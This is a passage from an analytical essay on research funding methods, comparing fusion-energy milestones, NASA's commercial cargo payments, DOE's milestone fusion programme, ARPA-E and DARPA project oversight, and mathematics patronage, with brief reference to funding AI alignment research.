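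SPARC may get there much sooner. Its stated aim is a gain of at least 2, and its projected triple product is about 6 × 10²¹, close to ITER's 7.4 × 10²¹. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has also postponed SPARC, which Wurzel and Hsu now list for 2027. The company raised another $1 billion in July 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), published a month later, gives the company's reasons for expecting SPARC to be the next machine after NIF to exceed a gain of 1. Pacific Fusion, another private company, has broken ground on a research campus in New Mexico (NNSA, 2026).

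### Old forecasts of fusion power

Some of the old forecasts for fusion, often mocked as the technology that is always thirty years away, depended on funding. The US government's 1976 plan for magnetic fusion set out several schedules, each with its own budget. It projected that a demonstration power plant could run by about 1990 if researchers received as much money as they could usefully spend, but might never run at the lowest level of funding. Spending rose for a few years and then, adjusted for inflation, fell below even that lowest level.

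Nobody tried the fast schedule, so the failure to build a plant by 1990 is weak evidence against the 1976 plan. The plan also does not prove that money was the only obstacle. NIF received its funding, and its scientists still missed their date by ten years because they had misjudged the physics. The 1976 planners could have made similar mistakes, which more money would only have revealed sooner.

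In 1980 the US magnetic fusion programme had a deadline of 2000 for a working power plant. By 2016 the government classified it as a science programme. Stephen Dean, president of the non-profit Fusion Power Associates, told Physics Today that the National Ignition Facility's stated purpose had changed in a similar way, with officials stressing weapons research once ignition proved difficult. Changing a project's goal can save useful work, but it also makes it harder for a funder to tell whether the original project failed.

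The European Commission was more careful in its December 2026 strategy. It wants laws, industry and finance ready by 2034 so that companies can build the first commercial plants in the EU, but Feore points out that 2034 is not a target date for generating electricity.

### A known target and an unknown route

Lawson could set a target in 1955, when no machine came near it, because the target follows from the conservation of energy and measured rates of fusion. It applies to any method of confining the plasma. The triple product is a better measure of progress than a count of papers or experiments because physicists can explain from theory why a higher value, at the right temperature, brings a plasma closer to net energy. Alignment researchers have no comparable equation for measuring their own progress.

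Researchers could not predict from the target alone how quickly machines would reach it. In 1995, TFTR was a factor of about four short of ideal ignition. A funder who extended the trend of the previous 26 years, one doubling every 20 months, would have expected a tokamak to close the gap by 1998. But more than thirty years after TFTR's record, no tokamak has beaten it. The next step needed a much larger machine or much stronger magnets, and governments were slow to pay for either. JET ran again with tritium in 2021 and 2023, but to prepare for ITER rather than to break the record.

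The triple product also leaves out most of what determines the price of electricity. A plant has to make its own tritium, survive years of neutron damage and be easy to repair. Wurzel and Hsu, who worked at the funding agency ARPA-E when they wrote their first paper, consider engineering cost and public acceptance as important as gain. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than tokamaks or laser fusion because they expect those designs to make cheaper or more acceptable power plants. A funder that ranked projects by triple product alone would have rejected most of these companies.

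## Writing milestones and paying only when they are met: NASA cargo flights and fusion companies

Private fusion companies are building machines too different to be judged by a single measurement. The US Department of Energy (DOE) asks each company to propose its own milestones and pays a fixed sum for each one it meets. DOE modelled this programme partly on one that NASA ran from 2006 to 2013 to get private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

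### How milestone payments work

The procedure has five steps:

1. The company proposes a series of milestones. The funder negotiates until both sides agree on each milestone and on how to tell whether the company has met it.
2. They fix a price for each milestone.
3. The company commits its own money as well. In both programmes, companies have covered more than half of the cost.
4. The company does the work and reports the result. At DOE, independent experts compare the report with the agreed criteria. At NASA, the agency and the company had to agree that the company had met the milestone.
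5. The funder pays the agreed price if the company has met the milestone, and nothing if it has not.

The usual alternative is for an agency to reimburse part of a company's costs as the work proceeds. In *Milestones-based Funding for Department of Energy Demonstration Projects* (2021), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, objects that a company can then receive more public money by taking longer. Suppose a piece of work should cost $4m and the funder is willing to bear half:

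| What happens | Funder reimburses half the cost | Funder offers a fixed price of $2m |
|---|---|---|
| The company succeeds for $4m | $2m | $2m |
| The company succeeds, but for $6m | $3m | $2m |
| The company spends $4m and fails | $2m | Nothing |

Under the fixed price, the company bears the risk instead. If it has a 60% chance of success, it will receive an average of $1.2m for $4m of work. The work is worth starting only if success would bring the company at least another $4.7m, perhaps from investors or future customers. A team without such prospects would need a price of about $6.7m to break even on average, and it would still have to cover the $4m before being paid.

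### NASA's cargo programme

NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and needed another way to supply the space station. It set aside $500 million and invited proposals in January 2006, as Hackler (2014) recounts in *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, the programme's official history. NASA specified a result, such as the ability to deliver 8,400 kg of cargo a year to low orbit, and let the companies choose the size of the vehicle, the number of flights and the launch site. The station had thousands of requirements for visiting spacecraft, so officials condensed the crucial ones into about 130 pages and let companies argue for exceptions.

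Twenty companies applied. NASA examined their business plans as well as their engineering, with help from a venture capitalist, and held detailed talks with six finalists. In August 2006 it promised SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million.

NASA and the companies attached payments to design reviews, tests and demonstration flights, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013). One of SpaceX's milestones required a spacecraft to reach the station, deliver cargo and bring other cargo back. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013) reports that SpaceX had met all 40 of its milestones by August 2012 and received $396 million for them. That averages almost $10 million per milestone.

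Some early milestones required each company to show that it was raising its share of private funding, so that NASA could leave a failing project before spending much on it. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough and missed several financial and technical milestones. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying $32.1 million, about 16% of the sum it had promised. It held a new competition and in February 2008 promised Orbital Sciences up to $170 million, slightly less than the $175 million it had saved.

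A financing milestone tests whether investors believe in a company, and their belief is only indirect evidence that its rocket will fly. The investors who turned down Rocketplane Kistler may have rejected a sound design. But the milestone did test something essential, because the project could not continue without private money.

The agreements also restricted NASA. Its ordinary contracts often let it withdraw at any time, but it could end these agreements only if the company consented or missed its milestones, or for reasons beyond NASA's control, such as Congress refusing to provide the money. Hackler explains that NASA accepted this limit to encourage private investors, who would otherwise have worried that the agency might change its mind.

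SpaceX and Orbital had each agreed to demonstrate a delivery in less than three years. SpaceX took five years and nine months, and Orbital took five years and seven months. NASA officials told the auditors that such projects typically take five to six years. Paying only for completed milestones therefore did not make development unusually fast.

The programme still cost $788 million, 58% more than the $500 million originally planned. In the 2011 financial year NASA added milestones to both agreements, including a first test flight for Orbital's rocket, and each agreement grew by $118 million. A fixed price limits what the funder pays for each milestone, but the funder can still decide later that it needs more milestones.

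NASA also used its cost model in 2011 to estimate that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4 billion as a traditional NASA project and $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including $90 million on an earlier, smaller rocket. The comparison does not isolate the effect of milestone payments, because SpaceX also differed from NASA's usual contractors in its design and the way it worked. Rocketplane Kistler had the same kind of agreement and never delivered any cargo.

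NASA also gave the companies a strong reason to finish by signing delivery contracts before either had reached the station. The contracts, signed in December 2008, were worth $3.5 billion for 20 deliveries, 12 by SpaceX and 8 by Orbital. They had their own payment schedules, and the auditors thought that NASA was paying Orbital too early. By mid-2013 Orbital was due to receive up to 70% of the money for six deliveries before it had flown a demonstration. NASA had made payment for the sixth delivery depend on a first test flight of the rocket, while the auditors wanted it to depend on a full demonstration at the station.

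NASA replied that waiting would have been riskier, because the station needed supplies and the hardware took a long time to build. Orbital completed its demonstration in September 2013, so the gamble succeeded. But if the flight had revealed a serious fault, NASA would already have paid for much of the hardware that needed rebuilding.

### The Energy Department's fusion programme

In May 2023 DOE chose eight fusion companies and offered them a total of $46 million for the first 18 months. Individual awards ranged from $3 million to $15 million, according to *Fusion Energy* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Congress had authorised up to $415 million through 2027 but had provided only about $86 million by the 2024 financial year. Four of the companies were reviving designs that government laboratories had mostly abandoned in favour of tokamaks, according to Physics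 Today's *What’s old is new in DOE’s choice of fusion hopefuls* (2023).

The two sides did not conclude their agreements until June 2024, mainly because they disagreed about intellectual property. Companies feared the government would gain rights to inventions the companies had largely paid for. The two sides eventually agreed that the government would have no rights to an invention until the company met a milestone and earned a payment. Two other companies told GAO they had not applied because of the standard terms on inventions, and one of them also thought the awards were small compared with its private capital.

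The talks took about a year, though the first phase was to last only 18 months. One recipient, Type One Energy, said it continued its research during the talks (Behr, 2024, *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers*). A company with investors can do that, but a small team that depends on the grant might have to stop work.

By January 2025, three of the eight companies had met early technical milestones, and DOE (2025) listed five of these milestones. Focused Energy had modelled a fuel target for a laser and shown that it could focus an ion beam. Realta Fusion had simulated a machine with a gain of at least 5. Thea Energy had narrowed its choice of magnetic field and had built and operated a magnet coil. Two of the five were results from hardware, and the other three came from calculation or design. Each milestone had a numerical pass mark, but most of the numbers are confidential, so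 outsiders have to trust DOE's reviewers.

In June 2025, DOE invited new companies to apply. It offered $10 million to newcomers and $15 million for additional work linked to a company in the programme, such as research on materials or simulation. The programme's manager, Colleen Nehl, said in Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) that new fusion companies had appeared since 2023 and the original eight no longer represented the field well. This time DOE refused to negotiate the terms on intellectual property. Applicants had eight days after a public briefing to submit a two-page outline and another fifteen to complete the application, including a few proposed milestones that they could negotiate with DOE later.

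The main task of the first phase was to produce a preconceptual design, which is a rough plan of a pilot power plant, and a roadmap of the research needed to build it. DOE had expected these in late 2025. It approved Zap Energy's design in May 2026, according to the company's announcement, *U.S. Department of Energy Approves Fusion Pilot Plant Preconceptual Design* (2026). It approved Xcimer's design and roadmap in June. Some of the delay may have been review time.

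In its fusion roadmap, DOE promises to continue the programme, according to Orrick's *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026). In October 2026 Xcimer announced an agreement for up to $30.5 million more, again payable as it meets milestones (World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award*, 2026). That is two-thirds of what all eight companies shared in the first phase. None of these announcements mentions a missed milestone or a company that left the programme, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because DOE and the companies have little reason to publicise failures.

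### What Commonwealth Fusion Systems did for its payments

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building the SPARC tokamak, has described its milestones in more detail than most. DOE offered it up to $15 million in the first phase, and CFS had met five milestones by the second half of 2026:

| Milestone | Payment | What the reviewers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Build and test a magnet for SPARC | $8m | Measurements of the magnet |
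| Licence for radioactive materials | $1.7m, together with the next | An official document |
| Work with local communities and on training workers | See above | Records of activities |
| Preconceptual design of ARC, the planned power plant | Not published | A design report |
| Roadmap for building ARC | Not published | A research plan |

Only the magnet test was an experiment. In *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy*, CFS says it tested a production magnet for a month under the conditions expected in SPARC. SPARC needs 18 of these magnets, and its compact design depends on their strength. The test removed a real doubt about whether CFS could build SPARC, but it could not show how well the plasma will hold its heat.

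The licence removes a legal obstacle. CFS first wrote that it was paid for applying for the licence, but later described the milestone as the licence's approval. The difference matters to a funder because a company can apply whenever it likes, but must satisfy a regulator to be approved. The work on communities and training may help CFS build and staff a plant, but it is not evidence that the plant would work.

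The ARC design describes a plant that would supply 400 megawatts of electricity. DOE had 14 independent experts assess the design and the roadmap, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. Such a review can catch parts that would not fit together or walls that could not survive the heat, but it cannot confirm untested assumptions. ARC relies on physics that SPARC has still to demonstrate. It also relies on making its own tritium, which GAO notes nobody has demonstrated on a large scale. CFS plans to test this at a British facility.

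Still, $8 million of the $9.7 million whose purpose CFS has disclosed went to the experiment. At most $5.3 million of the first-phase award remained for the two documents.

This account comes from CFS, which received money from the programme and wants it to grow. CFS also credits NASA's $788 million with enabling a $143 billion industry, but the $143 billion covers the whole US space industry, much of which existed before the cargo programme. DOE and GAO independently confirm how the milestone programme works, while the details of the magnet test and the expert reviews come only from CFS.

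### Did the programme attract private investment?

DOE reported in January 2025 that the eight companies had raised more than $350 million from private sources since it chose them, compared with $46 million of federal money. It described the programme as a catalyst for private funding, but it may have chosen companies that would have raised the money anyway.

Some of them had no trouble finding investors. When DOE announced its choice, CFS had already raised more than $2 billion and Zap more than $200 million. DOE's reviewers looked for credible technology and a credible business, as investors do, so the two groups would tend to pick the same companies even if neither paid attention to the other. The programme also requires companies to pay more than half the cost of their milestones, so they need some private money to take part.

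The $350 million is not unusually large for the industry either. Private fusion companies raised nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). At that average rate, they would raise about $3 billion in the 20 months that DOE counted, so the $350 million is about 12% of the industry's total. The eight companies made up about 18% of the 45 known fusion companies in 2024 and included the richest one. The comparison is rough because a few very large investments dominate the total.

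Companies outside the programme have also raised money. By June 2026, 17 fusion companies had raised more than $100 million each (Stanciuc, 2026, *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*), and at least nine of them were not among DOE's original eight companies.

There is some testimony on the other side, though it comes from people who run the programme or benefit from it. DOE officials told GAO that their vetting had made investors more confident, and Zap's chief executive, Benj Conway, told Physics Today that being chosen mattered more than the amount of money. An effect on investors is most plausible for a little-known company such as Xcimer, which had declared only $12 million of capital in a 2023 survey. It is less plausible for CFS, which had attracted far more money before DOE endorsed it.

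A fairer test would compare the eight companies with applicants that DOE's reviewers ranked just below them. If the two groups looked equally promising beforehand, a later difference in fundraising would be better evidence of the programme's effect. With so few companies, though, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

### Signs of a badly written milestone

The two programmes suggest several warning signs that a funder can look for before signing an agreement:

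- The team can meet the milestone just by making an effort. Applying for a licence and holding public meetings are examples.
- The milestone avoids the main doubt about the project. A plant design can pass review while the behaviour of the plasma remains unknown.
- The pass mark is a matter of taste. Two competent panels could disagree about whether a design is "feasible", but they should agree on whether a magnet reached a stated field strength.
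- Nobody except the team and the funder knows the pass mark. Some secrecy protects a company's inventions, but it also hides an easy test.
- The milestone prescribes a method. If NASA had dictated the size of the spacecraft, it might have excluded a better one.
- The funder pays before the decisive test, as NASA did for some of Orbital's deliveries.
- The team would meet the milestone at the same time without the payment. CFS needed its magnets and its licence for SPARC in any case, so the money may have changed little.

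The last sign is the hardest to judge, because a serious team would usually pursue a milestone on the direct path to the goal anyway. A funder can still reasonably pay for the milestone if the team is short of money or would otherwise reach it much later.

Many weak milestones become useful once the funder replaces an activity with a result:

| Weak milestone | Better milestone |
|---|---|
| Apply for a licence | Obtain the licence |
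| Carry out magnet tests | Run the magnet at a stated field for 30 days, with an independent engineer present |
| Show progress towards a delivery | Deliver a stated mass of cargo to the station |
| Publish a report on how a neural network works | Predict the network's answers to questions that another team has kept secret, within a stated error |

A stricter result is also riskier for the team. If the funder changes "apply" to "obtain", the team can lose its payment because a regulator is slow. The funder then has to raise the payment, extend the deadline or accept that fewer teams will seek the funding.

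### What made the method work for NASA

NASA wanted to buy the service it was helping companies develop. It paid SpaceX and Orbital up to $684 million for development and offered them delivery contracts worth about five times as much. The companies therefore had a reason to finish even though the milestone payments covered less than half their costs. As a future customer, NASA also knew what it needed. Fusion companies hope to sell electricity, which has an enormous market if the price is low enough. A proof about the safety of future AI systems has no comparable buyer.

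Private co-funding limited NASA's losses and provided a second opinion, since investors were risking their own money. Co-funding works best when a project could eventually make a profit. If nobody can sell the result, a failure to raise private money is weak evidence that the research is bad.

NASA could also verify the final result without trusting the companies' judgement, because astronauts on the station could see whether the cargo had arrived. Earlier milestones, such as design reviews, needed expert judgement, but the flights would expose a bad design that reviewers had approved. In fusion, SPARC's experiments should provide a similar check on some of the assumptions behind ARC.

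All of these conditions were present at once, and only three companies received money under the programme, so it is impossible to tell which condition mattered most. Rocketplane Kistler at least shows how they worked together. Private investors declined to fund the company, it missed milestones that NASA could check, and NASA still wanted the deliveries enough to find a replacement within four months.

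## Selecting, revising and stopping projects: DARPA and ARPA-E

NASA could judge SpaceX by whether its cargo reached the space station. Early research has no comparable delivery to judge, and the right tests often change as the work goes on. DARPA and its energy counterpart, ARPA-E, therefore let programme managers (called programme directors at ARPA-E) revise or stop projects partway through.

### The Heilmeier questions

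George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a research programme, and the agency still uses them. The left column follows DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, and the right column gives the weakness each question can reveal.

| Question | What a poor answer exposes |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? (No jargon allowed.) | A vague goal behind technical words |
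| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Ignorance of existing work, or a problem that somebody has already solved |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | An old approach under a new name, or a new one with nothing in its favour |
| Who cares? What difference would success make? | Work that could succeed completely and change nothing |
| What are the risks? | An applicant who has not looked for the likeliest cause of failure |
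| How much will it cost? | A budget that does not fit the plan |
| How long will it take? | A result that would come too late to matter |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | A project that nobody could ever declare a failure |

The last question makes applicants name their tests before they know the results. But applicants can learn to answer all eight questions fluently, so the manager still has to know the field well enough to judge whether a well-written answer is a good one. UC Davis' *Eight questions of Heilmeier Catechism* advises the university's researchers to address all eight in their next grant proposal, because most other US funding agencies have built them into their review criteria.

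Researchers on a hard-world agenda can answer "Who cares?" only conditionally. The question about exams is a bigger obstacle for some of them, such as researchers in agent foundations, who would struggle to describe any final exam. A funder who insists on one will in practice exclude them.

### Designing a programme and choosing teams

ARPA-E hires each programme director for three years. New directors spend the first 12 to 18 months designing a programme, inviting proposals and managing projects they inherited. They visit researchers, hold workshops and look for promising approaches that no company or other agency is funding. They then defend their programme idea to their colleagues. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, quoted former directors in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) as saying that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it.

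One early ARPA-E programme, announced in 2010, funded research on batteries for electric cars. A lithium-ion battery system then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E asked for $250 or less, and for at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram. It left the design open and spent $35 million on rival approaches, including new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium.

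Applicants usually begin with a short concept paper. By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had received 10,227 concept papers and encouraged full applications for 19% of them. It chose 24% of the 2,335 full applications, some of which came from programmes that didn't require a concept paper. Overall, about one idea in twenty reached award negotiations.

At ARPA-E, three outside experts typically score each full application, and the applicant can reply to their comments. The programme director then recommends which projects to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. If a director has a conflict of interest, a colleague handles that application. DARPA's managers have even more freedom, because the agency does not use outside peer review.

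Finally, the director and the team agree on a budget, a timetable and technical milestones. The average award is $2.3 million.

### Choosing against the reviewers' advice

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but does not have to follow them, so researchers can compare the proposals its directors chose with those that scored highest. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) does this for 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015, all for programmes with a specific technical target. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential impact, technical merit, team and management plan, and ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

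For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals by mean score and set a cutoff so that the number above it matched the number the director had funded. If the director funded nine, for example, the cutoff came after the nine highest-scoring proposals. A simple ranking would have rejected any funded project below the cutoff.

They then looked at the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, worth $393 million in total. Of these, 55% came from below the line. The share would have been closer to 69% if directors had ignored the scores entirely, so the directors agreed with the reviewers to some extent. An extra point on the mean score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, compared with 47 percentage points under a strict ranking.

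ARPA-E's directors particularly liked proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest score was associated with a chance of selection 16 percentage points higher, while the lowest score made no detectable difference. Directors would therefore tend to prefer a proposal scored 5, 3 and 1 to one scored 3 by every reviewer, although a ranking by mean score would treat the two equally.

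Part of this effect arises because proposals with one very high score also tend to have other good scores. When Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the median score, the effect of the highest score fell to about 6 points. It grew stronger again when they excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews.

Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even among proposals with the same mean score. But only 2% of reviews used the word, and Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, so this could be a coincidence.

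None of this proves that the reviews influenced the directors, who are also experts and may have liked the same proposals for their own reasons. In interviews, several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. Some gave less weight to reviewers who were judging work far from their own speciality or who marked everyone harshly. Directors also wanted a variety of approaches within a programme. The typical reviewer read only six proposals, so could not tell whether the director already had similar ones.

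### What the low-scored projects produced

If the reviewers had been right, the projects below the line should have done worse than the other funded projects. Goldstein and Kearney compared the two groups, controlling for programme, award size and type of organisation. The last column shows 95% confidence intervals calculated from their published standard errors.

| Output by early 2016 | All projects | Low-scored projects, in percentage points | Range consistent with the data |
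|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Private funding, a new company or other market activity | 32% | 3.1 higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |
| Any of these | 75% | 4.2 higher | 10 lower to 18 higher |

The two groups did about equally well, but the ranges are wide enough to allow a large difference in either direction. When Goldstein and Kearney ranked proposals by their lowest score instead, projects below the cutoff were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application. That was one of fifteen comparisons, so it may also be chance, but it is a small reason not to ignore detractors completely.

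Even a precise result would be weak evidence of the projects' final value. The oldest had started only six years earlier, and ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system, which takes decades. A patent application shows that somebody thinks an idea is new, but not that it will ever be cheap enough to use. Most of the value may also come from a few projects, so two groups could have identical publication rates even if one contained nearly all the value.

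The table cannot show whether ARPA-E's directors choose better than reviewers, because directors chose both groups in it. ARPA-E never funded the high-scoring proposals that its directors turned down, so nobody knows what those proposals would have produced.

Michael Kearney disclosed working as an investor at The Engine Ventures, which backs some companies that have received ARPA-E money. Both authors had also consulted on the National Academies' 2017 assessment, which draws its project statistics from their analysis, so neither work independently confirms the other. Some of the data come from recipients, who report their own patents and investments. An audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) found that ARPA-E did not consistently check what recipients told it about their use of funded inventions.

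### Quarterly reviews

Once a project is running, the team reports to its director every quarter and the two sides meet. The director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. According to the National Academies, directors rated 55% of quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The ratings tended to persist:

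| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red projects therefore improved within three months. A red rating does not automatically end a project, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row. The lead researcher may have been ill, or the team may have found a way round the obstacle. A rule that ended every project after two consecutive red quarters would have stopped roughly a quarter of all projects, since 39% had a red quarter at some point and another usually followed.

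The directors stopped far fewer projects. They ended 25 early, nearly all after a red rating. The National Academies give the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the 25 equal either 6% or 11% of that number. Directors were much more willing to give projects extra time. The average project grew by half a year and $0.2 million.

In *Know when to fold ‘em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that directors changed timetables more than anything else and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Extra time can be a reward, but a team that has fallen behind needs it too. Still, directors sometimes expanded successful work, and Azoulay and colleagues report that well-rated projects were likely to receive larger budgets.

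Projects whose time or budget was cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. This is consistent with directors recognising weak projects and limiting the loss. But a cut can also disrupt good work, and nobody can observe what the same projects would have achieved without it.

Directors revise milestones as well as budgets. If a team misses a milestone, the director asks what the team learned and whether the target was too ambitious, and may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team succeeds easily, the director may make later milestones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and 17% had such changes at least once a year. The true figures are probably higher, because ARPA-E's database often did not show changes to an existing milestone's target or date.

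This flexibility removes a weakness of fixed milestone payments, under which a team can lose money for discovering that its original plan was wrong. But it makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a project can turn green when the research improves or when the director lowers the target. ARPA-E did not systematically record why directors changed milestones, so the National Academies could not tell how often each happened. A funder can easily avoid this problem by recording the original milestone alongside the new one, with the date and reason for the change.

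### When the manager leaves

A director who spends 18 months on design has 18 months left to manage the projects, which last about 33 months on average. Most projects therefore run past their director's term. In the 2017 assessment, 70% of projects had at least one change of director. Contractors with technical expertise help the next director take over.

The fixed term is meant to make directors bolder, because they have no long career at the agency to protect and must act quickly to achieve anything. An official in another part of the Energy Department told the National Academies that managers there stay for a very long time and build up groups of supporters, which inhibits debate.

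The National Academies found no sign that a change of director harmed projects. Projects that changed director were no more likely than others to end early or finish with a red rating, and they were more likely to file a patent application. Project length, rather than the new director, may explain the patent result, because a longer project has more time both to lose its director and to file a patent. The analysis controlled for a project's planned length but, as the National Academies describe it, not for later extensions.

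ARPA-E can replace its directors because many engineers understand batteries. A small research field may have only a few people who could judge its projects, and most of them may be applicants.

### Evaluations of ARPA-E

The National Academies concluded in 2017 that ARPA-E should keep giving its directors this freedom. They found no evidence that it lowered short-term performance, but they did not expect the agency to have transformed anything after six years. Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, told them there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency of this type.

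The history of data storage shows how hard it is to decide when to stop a project. In the mid-1980s, after more than three decades of development, magnetic tape still stored less information per dollar than printed paper, and its progress seemed to have levelled off. Magnetic disks had improved very quickly until about 1970 and then slowed down. Both overtook paper by the mid-1990s, as the National Academies point out, but a reviewer in 1985 could reasonably have recommended stopping work on either.

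The National Academies published a second evaluation of ARPA-E in August 2026. By then the agency had spent more than $4.2 billion on over 1,700 projects. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that at least 173 companies had grown out of these projects and raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors. Grist adds that around 40% of grants led other companies to enter the same area after a start-up had shown that a technology was feasible.

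These totals include money that some companies would have raised anyway. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports a more useful comparison, in which companies that won an award went on to gain more patents and funding than rejected applicants. The award may have helped them, or the directors may have picked companies that were already stronger. Either would be to the agency's credit, but the comparison does not show whether a panel of reviewers with the same money would have done worse.

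ARPA-E paid for the 2026 evaluation. The National Academies disclosed that one committee member advised a fund with investments in companies that ARPA-E supported, and that another supervised staff the agency was funding. The Academies judged both conflicts unavoidable because they needed people with that experience.

The evaluation criticised the agency's hiring, which had drifted towards people late in their careers and from national laboratories. A large majority of directors had never worked at a start-up. The committee wanted ARPA-E to set performance measures that reward risk-taking, and to report what it learned from projects that missed their milestones. Those lessons could save other funders money, but the president has repeatedly tried to shrink or abolish the agency, so it has good reason to talk mainly about its successes.

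### DARPA's changes of course

DARPA has changed how closely it manages researchers several times. In the 1960s, when Jack Ruina was one of its directors, it gave great freedom to its managers, who backed able people. Robert Taylor, who managed the forerunner of the internet, gave the contract to a team built around a small firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, instead of the much larger Raytheon, because he thought the team was a better cultural fit.

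During the Vietnam War DARPA moved towards military applications, and Congress demanded that military research have a direct and apparent link to a specific military function. Heilmeier then stressed milestones and go/no-go reviews.

The Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, set a schedule for progress in machine intelligence. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years. Its planners set dates for advances in chips, computer vision and expert systems (programs that follow rules taken from human specialists). They intended to combine these advances in a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

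The vehicle needed better vision software and much faster computers, and a delay in one held up the other. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace. Regular demonstrations encouraged the contractor to make the vehicle work on its own test road, which was easier than giving it vision that would work anywhere. DARPA had dropped the vehicle by the end of the decade.

The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount the programme's history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Azoulay and colleagues believe Roland and Shiman are the only academic researchers with inside access to DARPA's archives. The programme produced useful technology but never achieved its goal of machine intelligence. In the historians' view, that goal gave many projects a common vision but did not solve the problem of coordinating them.

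The schedule was only partly to blame. The computers of the 1980s were also far too slow for the task, and patient funding would not have changed that within ten years. But the planners had set dates for discoveries without knowing how hard they would be to make. Speech recognition, another part of the initiative, was easier to track because research groups could test their programs on the same recordings and compare error rates. A funder can measure this kind of progress every year without promising when the problem will be solved.

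DARPA gave researchers more freedom again in the 1990s. Tony Tether, its director from 2001, wanted to close the gap between scientific discoveries and military use. He brought back go/no-go reviews that could end a project. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's funding that went to academic researchers fell by half, while the agency's total budget stayed about the same.

### Who does the exploring?

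Critics such as the computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson argued in 2005 that reviews every 12 to 18 months do not suit long-range university research. A doctoral student may need five years to answer a difficult question, and a professor who has to show results after one year will choose an easier one. Repeated reviews also raise the chance of stopping a good project by mistake. A good project with an 80% chance of passing each review has a 51% chance of passing three.

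The go/no-go reviews may not have caused the fall in academic funding. Tether also wanted technology closer to military use, which companies are better placed than universities to supply. DARPA might have moved money towards companies even without the reviews.

Manso's theory predicts that people explore less when they can lose their funding for failing early. Azoulay and colleagues, who defend the ARPA model, accept that it gives researchers less freedom but argue that the programme manager does most of the exploring. The manager looks for a neglected problem and funds several risky approaches to it. If seven out of ten fail, the programme can still succeed, and the manager has learned which approaches to drop.

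This is plausible when each approach needs only a few years and the manager can recognise a promising result. But the seven teams have still lost their funding, and others who expect the same treatment may propose safer work, which would leave the manager with fewer risky ideas to choose from.

The argument is also weaker for research that takes longer than a manager's term. DARPA can continue a line of work after the manager leaves, because its offices plan over decades. It supported alternatives to silicon chips long before industry was much interested. ARPA-E has about a tenth of DARPA's budget and cannot be sure of receiving any money next year, so it sets aside the full cost of each project at the start. This protects a three-year project from budget cuts but does not guarantee money to continue the work afterwards. A hard-world agenda that needs a decade would outlast two or three managers,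 and each new manager could decide to explore something else.

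## Supporting work without deliverables: the patronage of mathematics

Mathematicians also spend a decade on some questions, and for most of that time they may have only partial results to show a funder. Patrons support them anyway, without agreeing on deliverables. The patrons rely on other mathematicians to judge who is good and which problems matter, and in the end on whether the proofs hold.

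### Choosing people instead of projects

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton began in 1930 with a gift of $5 million from Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, who had sold their department store the year before. Its first director, Abraham Flexner, gave a small number of professors good salaries and no teaching duties. Albert Einstein was one of the first.

Flexner started with mathematics partly because it was cheap: mathematicians needed little more than offices and blackboards. He also found that experts agreed more about who the best mathematicians were than about the best people in any other subject. A patron who cannot follow the research depends on this agreement to decide whom to support.

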